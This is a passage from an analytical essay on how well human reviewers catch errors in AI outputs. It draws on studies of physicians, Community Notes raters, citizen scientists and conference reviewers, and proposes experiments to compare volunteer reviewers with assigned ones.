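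Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, which justifies only slightly more confidence. If research turns up a contradiction for one in five wrong answers and never for a right one, someone who starts out 75 per cent confident and finds no contradiction should become about 79 per cent confident. When a contradiction does turn up, confidence should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63 per cent, but in the experiment it rose. Participants must have given too much weight to finding no contradiction or, as Recchia and colleagues suggest, taken support for one of the model's claims as support for its whole answer.

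People who spent 20 minutes on a question were probably not inattentive. They mainly lacked the expertise to know what would count against the answer, and the suggestions didn't make up for this. Experts examined the suggestions for the questions the model got wrong and judged only 39 per cent likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A reviewer who later found out how little those 16 hours of research had achieved might still reasonably disengage.

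Information against the answer seems more useful. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, also describes an experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with an AI model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong. However, the arguments gave no clear advantage across all the questions. Accuracy was 73 per cent with them and 69 per cent without them, while the model alone got 75 per cent right. Arguments against a right answer can presumably mislead people too.

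### A system that gets worse

A reviewer who doesn't know the system's current error rate can still spot a wrong output, but may check too little because the system used to be good. A November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether physicians notice such a decline. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers reduced its reliability in steps from 90 to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw.

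The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) remarked without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

The physicians weren't simply copying the system, which counts against inattention as the explanation. Copying would have made them 90 per cent accurate in the first block and always wrong in the last. Instead, they must have rejected the system's correct answer in at least nine cases out of 100 in the first block, and they answered more than half of the cases correctly in the last.

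Physicians who are unsure of their own judgment will also struggle to notice when a system gets worse. If nobody tells them the right answers, their main clue is how often they disagree with the system. The table shows this for a yes-or-no question, assuming the reviewer and the system make mistakes independently.

| Reviewer's own accuracy | Disagreements when the AI is right 90% of the time | Disagreements when it is right 60% of the time |
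|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 41% |
| 65% | 38% | 47% |

Disagreements nearly triple for the better reviewer, but for the weaker one they rise from about 7.6 to 9.4 in every 20 cases, an increase that even an attentive person could easily overlook.

Inability therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as inattention, particularly in the last block, where the evidence was misleading. Neely doesn't report how accurately the same physicians classify the same sounds without the system, and that figure is needed to settle the question. An accuracy of about 58 per cent would mean they had little to contribute once the system failed, whereas 85 per cent would mean the system had drawn them away from correct judgments. Neely also notes that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

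An organisation can detect a decline more easily than a single reviewer can, because it can compare results across thousands of decisions. But telling reviewers the overall error rate may do harm. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on it. An average can also hide the errors that matter, a risk that Gaube and colleagues mention for monitoring tools in radiology.

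In the earlier example of letters about shared housing, 1 per cent of all letters were wrong, but 9 per cent of those about shared housing were. With a break-even rate of 6.7 per cent, a clerk who had only the overall figure would not check any letters, while a clerk who had separate figures would check those about shared housing. The office has to keep these figures up to date, which it can do only if someone rechecks a sample of the letters.

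### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to withhold the system's answer until reviewers have formed their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI system's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argued that such measures can reduce over-reliance. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first seemed to help some people who solved puzzles under time pressure.

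Neely reports that physicians who judged the heart sounds before seeing the system's answer did no better overall than those who saw it at once. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. The groups were small, so it's hard to tell how much of this gap is due to chance. But if the main problem had been that physicians weren't engaging with the sounds, making them answer first should have helped.

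Judging a case before seeing the AI's output can help only if the reviewer has enough information to judge it well. A clerk who works out the amount from the file can compare that figure with the letter, but a clerk who must guess without the file gains nothing and may become attached to the guess. When there are only two possible answers, a system that is always wrong also confirms every mistake the reviewer makes and contradicts every correct judgment.

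Withholding the answer therefore best suits reviewers who have the source and the skill to use it but tend to skip the check. To save time, the office could ask for an independent judgment on only a random sample of letters, which would also show how often the clerk and the system disagree.

### No agreed standard

The people who compared aquarium tickets, like the statistics tutors, had no agreed standard. Prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In another task, a participant saw that the agent had returned only five of six relevant recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

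*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that its researchers had meant to score participants' judgments simply as correct or incorrect, but realised during their second study that "insufficient information" was a valid judgment of some answers.

Without a standard, the reviewer has to decide what counts as an error in each case before looking for one. This takes effort, and a colleague may disagree with the result. A reviewer whose objections keep ending in disputes about taste has good reason to stop raising them, and then to stop looking for errors. More source material won't solve this, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer.

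A standard can also be too narrow. The fruit-fly analysis would have passed because the tolerance covered only the final number, but the laboratory also cared how the agent had calculated it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define in advance what counts as an incident and include departures from accepted methods.

### What to provide first

The standard should come first because it determines which other information is relevant. For a benefits letter, it might require the amount and deadline to match the file. The source comes next, preferably open at the entry the reviewer needs. Jain and colleagues' raters seemed to do better with search results and quotations than without them. Current error rates for different kinds of output can then show the reviewer where to use this evidence. The system's explanation comes last because it tends to make reviewers agree with the system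 whether or not the system is right. No experiment has compared all of these, so the order is inferred from separate studies.

Whether further information is worth reading depends on how many more errors it helps the reviewer find in the same time. Suppose again that the clerk has 420 minutes for 600 letters, chooses letters at random, and catches 70 per cent of the errors in letters checked for four minutes each. All the figures in this example are invented.

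| What the office adds | Minutes per check | Letters checked | Errors caught in checked letters | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 105 | 70% | 12.25% |
| The system's full log | 6 | 70 | 80% | 9.3% |
| A link to the right entry in the file | 2 | 210 | 70% | 24.5% |

Reading the log makes each check better, but it takes so long that the clerk finds fewer errors overall. Even if the log helped the clerk catch every error in the letters they checked, they would find only 11.7 per cent of all errors. It could still be worth reading for a few letters that already look suspicious.

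When an agent can reach a plausible result by a wrong method, reviewers need to see some of the steps from the start, though seldom all of them. One scientist in the laboratory used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The graph takes seconds to read, but it wouldn't reveal labels that are off by one frame, which would need a separate check. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. They also advise organisations to secure access to an agent's full logs before adopting it, so that someone can investigate when a quick check finds a problem.

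## Whether findings from volunteer reviewers apply to assigned ones

Many people who check machine outputs are unpaid volunteers who choose what to check and stop when they like. Assigned reviewers, such as a clerk who reviews letters in a benefits office, do the task because a manager gave it to them. The volunteers' work is unusually well documented because some of their platforms publish every rating. To learn from these records, an employer needs to know which of the volunteers' habits an assigned reviewer would share.

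### Three groups called volunteers

People use "volunteer" for three groups. Unpaid reviewers choose the role and can quit at any time. Paid study participants choose a study, which usually lasts an hour or two. Employees who offer to take on review earn their normal wage, and once they have accepted, they may have to ask a manager before refusing a case or quitting.

The word "volunteer" best fits the unpaid reviewers, whose situation differs most from that of a clerk assigned to review. Most experiments on bonuses and time pressure used paid participants, and the tutors who read chat logs were doing a job, so neither group provides evidence of how unpaid reviewers behave.

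### Raters of AI-written notes on X

On the social network X, users can propose short corrections, called Community Notes, to posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people who normally disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those displayed.

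Raters on Community Notes can't keep up with the number of notes. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, they gave AI notes about 1.72 million ratings between September 2025 and March 2026, yet 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human ones still had the status "needs more ratings". That status also covers notes that a filter has blocked for drawing support mainly from one political side. The R Street Institute counts 7,040 AI notes as short of ratings, less than a third of the AI notes with that status.

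Drop-out is easiest to see in collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026. An AI model drafts the note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all such notes up to early May, on 10,600 posts. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9 per cent also rated the second, 30.5 per cent the third and 21.7 per cent the fifth. Some of the others may have lost interest, but some may not have seen the new version or may have thought one rating was enough.

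Few people rated these AI-written notes. The median note had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. Most of these raters were experienced, with an average of 936 past ratings, compared with 252 among people who rated other notes.

None of this shows how many wrong notes the raters catch, because they judge whether a note is helpful and nobody has established which notes are wrong. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker field-tested their AI system and collected 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters across the political spectrum judged its notes more helpful than human ones. The AI notes may have been better, or raters may have responded to their neutral tone and longer lists of sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes with glaring errors, including one that treated Donald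 Trump's presidency as over, and says that raters voted these down. A few such examples can't show how many subtler errors raters approved.

### Avoiding the hard claims

The best evidence on raters' effort predates the AI writers. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 survey participants how difficult it would be to check the claims in 2,250 posts about vaccines, each of which had at least one proposed note. Posts that participants judged hardest to check had a 5.0 per cent chance of getting a public note, compared with 9.3 per cent for the easiest.

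People proposed as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones. But the leading note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each added point on the five-point difficulty scale, while the number of "not helpful" ratings did not clearly change. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoided hard claims instead of arguing about them.

The data are observational, so other explanations remain possible. Notes on hard claims cited slightly fewer sources, and some may have failed because they were worse notes. Participants also often disagreed about how difficult a post was, but random disagreement would tend to hide a link between difficulty and failure rather than create one.

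### Citizen scientists who come and go

Gravity Spy is a project on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help classify scientific data. The volunteers sort bursts of noise from gravitational-wave detectors alongside a machine-learning system. They give a second opinion on the same data, which is similar to reviewing but not identical. *Gravity Spy* (2023) reports that volunteers made an average of 235 classifications before dropping out, but the median was two. At least half therefore stopped after one or two, and a small group made most of the classifications.

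How unevenly people contribute may depend partly on what they see. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), a model retired many images early, and the work was spread over a larger share of the volunteers than in an earlier round of similar size. The astronomers think the remaining images may have been more interesting, but they didn't test this.

Volunteers' accuracy is also hard to interpret if they can avoid difficult cases. *The LOFAR Two-Metre Sky Survey (LoTSS)* (2023) describes a Zooniverse project in which volunteers matched radio sources to objects in optical images. The astronomers scored each volunteer by how often their answers agreed with other volunteers' answers. Some volunteers scored so high that the astronomers suspect them of reloading the page to skip any source without an obvious answer. The astronomers couldn't confirm this because Zooniverse's data don't include abandoned classifications.

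Skipping cases can badly distort a reviewer's measured detection rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of easy errors and 30 per cent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The measured rate is 90 per cent if the reviewer skips every hard case, but 60 per cent if a manager assigns the same reviewer all the cases.

### BOSC 2026

The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference (BOSC) is an intermediate case, because its reviewers are unpaid but the organisers assign them abstracts. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes an AI system that examined the 60 submissions for 2026 before the human reviewers decided on them. Among other things, the system tried to build and run the software. The 28 reviewers could consult its findings but didn't have to.

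Seventeen of the reviewers answered a survey afterwards. Ten said they had not assessed whether the software ran, nine said they had tested at least some of it by hand, and four said they had relied on the AI system's result. Reviewers could choose several answers, so the same person may have tested one program and skipped another.

The ten reviewers who skipped the question should not be called disengaged, because it was optional, answering it could take hours, and the organisers had asked reviewers not to repeat the check with their own AI tools. If the form had required an answer, these reviewers would have had to run the software, copy the AI system's result or guess. A review with a copied or guessed answer would have looked complete.

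Of the 15 respondents who had looked at the AI system's findings, nine said they always double-checked them and six said they sometimes did. Two noticed errors, both minor, but Ohta and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so they can't say how many the reviewers missed. Fifteen of the 17 respondents (88 per cent) used the findings, but 11 reviewers didn't answer the survey, so the share among all 28 could be anywhere from 54 to 93 per cent.

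### The argument for applying the findings

To apply findings from volunteers directly to assigned reviewers, one would have to assume that both groups

1. do the same task;
2. have the same limits of attention;
3. have the same motives;
4. are equally free to choose their cases and to leave.

Not every finding depends on all four assumptions. A finding about how often people overlook a rare target on a screen depends mainly on the first two, while a finding about how long people keep reviewing depends on all four.

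Volunteer and assigned reviewers do only partly the same task. A Community Notes rater judges whether a note would help readers, and in about half of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, raters gave as a reason that the post didn't need a note. A clerk checks whether an amount is right. A note also needs about ten ratings before it can appear, so one careless rater has little influence, but a careless clerk can send out a wrong letter.

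X doesn't display an AI note that nobody rates, so when volunteers lose interest, both right and wrong notes stay hidden. But if a clerk assigned to review letters loses interest and keeps signing, all the letters go out, including any with errors. Low participation on X is therefore a poor guide to how much harm inattentive clerks would do.

Findings about the limits of attention are the safest to apply to assigned reviewers. Being unpaid doesn't change how much of a screen a person can see, and professionals miss rare targets too. But volunteers can stop when they get tired, while an assigned clerk may have four more hours to work. The clerk may therefore reach limits that volunteers seldom do, and volunteers' records could make the job look easier than it is.

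Volunteer and assigned reviewers differ most obviously in their motives. Some contributors to Community Notes want to correct people they disagree with politically, and others may want privileges. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that since September 2022, contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdicts. This gives unpaid raters a reason to guess what the majority will think, much as an employee might guess what a manager wants.

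Volunteers may also want to see that their work has an effect, as the tutors did. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters find it satisfying when a note they rated appears publicly, and that this might keep them involved, but they didn't measure it. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) tested a similar idea on people who write notes, comparing new writers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Publication seemed to raise the chance of writing another note by 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5.

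A stronger hint came in May 2025, when all notes briefly disappeared from X and the number of contributors fell to 57 per cent of its usual level. Many people evidently stopped when nobody could see their work. Those who carried on may not have noticed or minded.

Assigned reviewers mostly lack volunteers' freedom to choose cases and to leave. A clerk who finds AI-written letters tiresome can't refuse to review them, whereas volunteers can refuse a whole class of work. For example, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), some open-source software projects restrict or reject AI-generated contributions.

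A volunteer who doesn't want to check a difficult claim can leave it for somebody else, but a clerk assigned to review a letter has to sign it or object to it. For a reluctant clerk, signing it unread may be easiest. If assigned reviewers share the avoidance that Wack and colleagues describe, an office could therefore complete reviews at a normal rate while the hardest cases get the least careful reviews.

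### How drop-out can flatter volunteers

Even if volunteers and clerks had the same task and freedom, the volunteers who remain may be unusual people. Suppose the 10 per cent of volunteers who stay catch 80 per cent of errors, and the 90 per cent who leave would have caught 40 per cent. An employer who studies only those who stay will expect a detection rate of 80 per cent. Assigning the task to everyone would yield

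0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 40 = 44 per cent.

Including data from the people who left doesn't necessarily help, because they did so little of the work. The next example keeps the invented detection rates but uses Gravity Spy's average of 235 classifications per volunteer and median of two, treating each classification as a review.

| | Leave early | Stay | All volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 100 |
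| Reviews per person | 2 | 2,332 | 235 on average |
| Detection rate | 40% | 80% | 79.7% |

The overall rate is almost the same as the rate for the ten who stayed, because they did more than 99 per cent of the reviews. If all 100 people reviewed the same number of outputs, the overall rate would again be 44 per cent.

The people who leave may not be worse reviewers, as the example assumes they are. Someone who would have been excellent might leave because they have a demanding job. The data on collaborative notes are mixed. People who rate these notes tend to be more experienced and more polarised than other raters. Suggestions from people who had rated many of the notes were associated with larger improvements in the next version, but suggestions from people with more extreme political leanings were associated with smaller ones, and the two differences were about equally large.

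The volunteers who stay may also have become good through practice, in which case assigned reviewers could improve too and 44 per cent would be too pessimistic. Researchers could test this by comparing the first 20 reviews by people who later stayed with the first 20 by people who left soon afterwards. If those who stayed already caught 80 per cent of errors, they were better from the start. Practice would be the likelier explanation if both groups caught 40 per cent.

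If an office asks its staff for volunteers, some clerks will probably offer because they like careful work and others because they want to avoid answering the phone. Neither reason guarantees that they will still be attentive in six months.

### When pay displaces unpaid motives

Paying volunteers to make them more like employees can weaken the reasons they had before. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, students solved puzzles in three sessions, and one group received money for each solution in the second session only. After the pay stopped, that group spent less of its free time on the puzzles than it had in the first session, while students who were never paid spent slightly more. The experiment was small and the difference was not conclusive.

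Pay can also reduce effort while people are still receiving it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that teenagers who collected donations for charity without pay raised more than those promised 1 per cent of what they collected. Those promised 10 per cent raised more than the 1 per cent group, but no more than the unpaid group. This result is more relevant to an office than Deci's, because employers normally keep paying their staff.

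Later work supports a narrower effect. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected rewards tended to reduce people's interest in a task afterwards, while praise tended to increase it. Judy Cameron and colleagues replied in 2001 that the harm was limited to tasks people already found interesting, and that rewards could increase interest in dull ones.

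Studies of blood donors have also had mixed results. In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, offering a small payment made women less willing to become donors but had no clear effect on men. In later field experiments in the United States by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, gift cards increased donations.

None of these experiments involved looking for errors, and they don't support a general rule that pay discourages volunteers. Pay seems most likely to discourage people when they already enjoy the work or take pride in doing it for free, and when the amount is small enough to feel insulting. A conference that offered its unpaid reviewers €2 per abstract might meet both conditions.

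Most assigned reviewers have less intrinsic motivation to lose, because they already work for money. But a clerk who checks letters out of concern for claimants might start seeing each check as a transaction if the office begins paying €3.33 per error found. The bonus experiments can't rule this out, because their participants were promised payment from the start.

### Which findings should carry over

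Findings about what people can see or work out should apply best to assigned reviewers. Neither an employee nor a volunteer can detect a wrong amount without the file. At BOSC, the AI system tried to build 44 pieces of software and could not fully test 18 of them, because they needed things such as special hardware, a commercial licence or a large database. A paid reviewer with an ordinary laptop would have had the same difficulty, though an employer can buy the licence.

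Automatic warnings probably influence assigned reviewers too. Wikipedia flags edits for its moderators when an automated score suggests they may be damaging. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) compared edits with nearly identical scores on either side of the cut-off. Moderators were more likely to undo the flagged edits, while edits just below the first cut-off had only about a 5.5 to 5.8 per cent chance of being undone. An assigned reviewer with a long queue has at least as much reason to rely on flags, and may likewise neglect outputs without them.

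It is much more doubtful that findings about persistence apply to assigned reviewers. Most early raters of a collaborative note don't rate its later versions, but we can't infer that most clerks would stop reading letters at the same point. A wage may keep some clerks attentive for longer. It may also keep others working after they lose interest, so that those who would have quit as volunteers instead sign without reading. We can't distinguish these two outcomes by counting how many people are still reviewing.

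It is equally uncertain whether assigned reviewers would respond to pay as volunteers do, or match the detection rates of volunteers who chose their own cases. If volunteers avoid hard cases, an employer could use their detection rate as a rough upper limit for assigned reviewers, but not if volunteers prefer hard cases, as some experts do.

### A comparison that would settle it

No study has given volunteers and assigned reviewers the same AI outputs and counted the errors each group caught. Comparing existing groups would not be enough to isolate the effect of how reviewers got the role, because the groups would also differ in skill, experience and motives.

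A large benefits office could test some of these differences separately. It could ask all its clerks whether they wanted to review AI-written letters, then randomly assign the task to some who said yes and some who said no. Every reviewer would have the same pay, files and time per letter, and the office would plant the same errors in the letters. The difference in detection rates between the two groups would show how much wanting the role matters. To measure the effect of choosing cases, the office could let a random half of each group pass difficult letters to a colleague.

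The trial would have to last for months and include clerks who ask to leave, because dropping them from the results would repeat the error in the example above. If clerks' detection rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, the office would need roughly 35 clerks in each group to have a good chance of noticing a 10-point difference between the groups.

The effect of pay needs a separate test with people who currently review unpaid. A conference could offer a fee to a random half of its reviewers and plant faults in some of the AI system's findings. BOSC alone would be too small, because with 14 reviewers in each half and the same spread in detection rates, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. Several conferences would have to run the test together.
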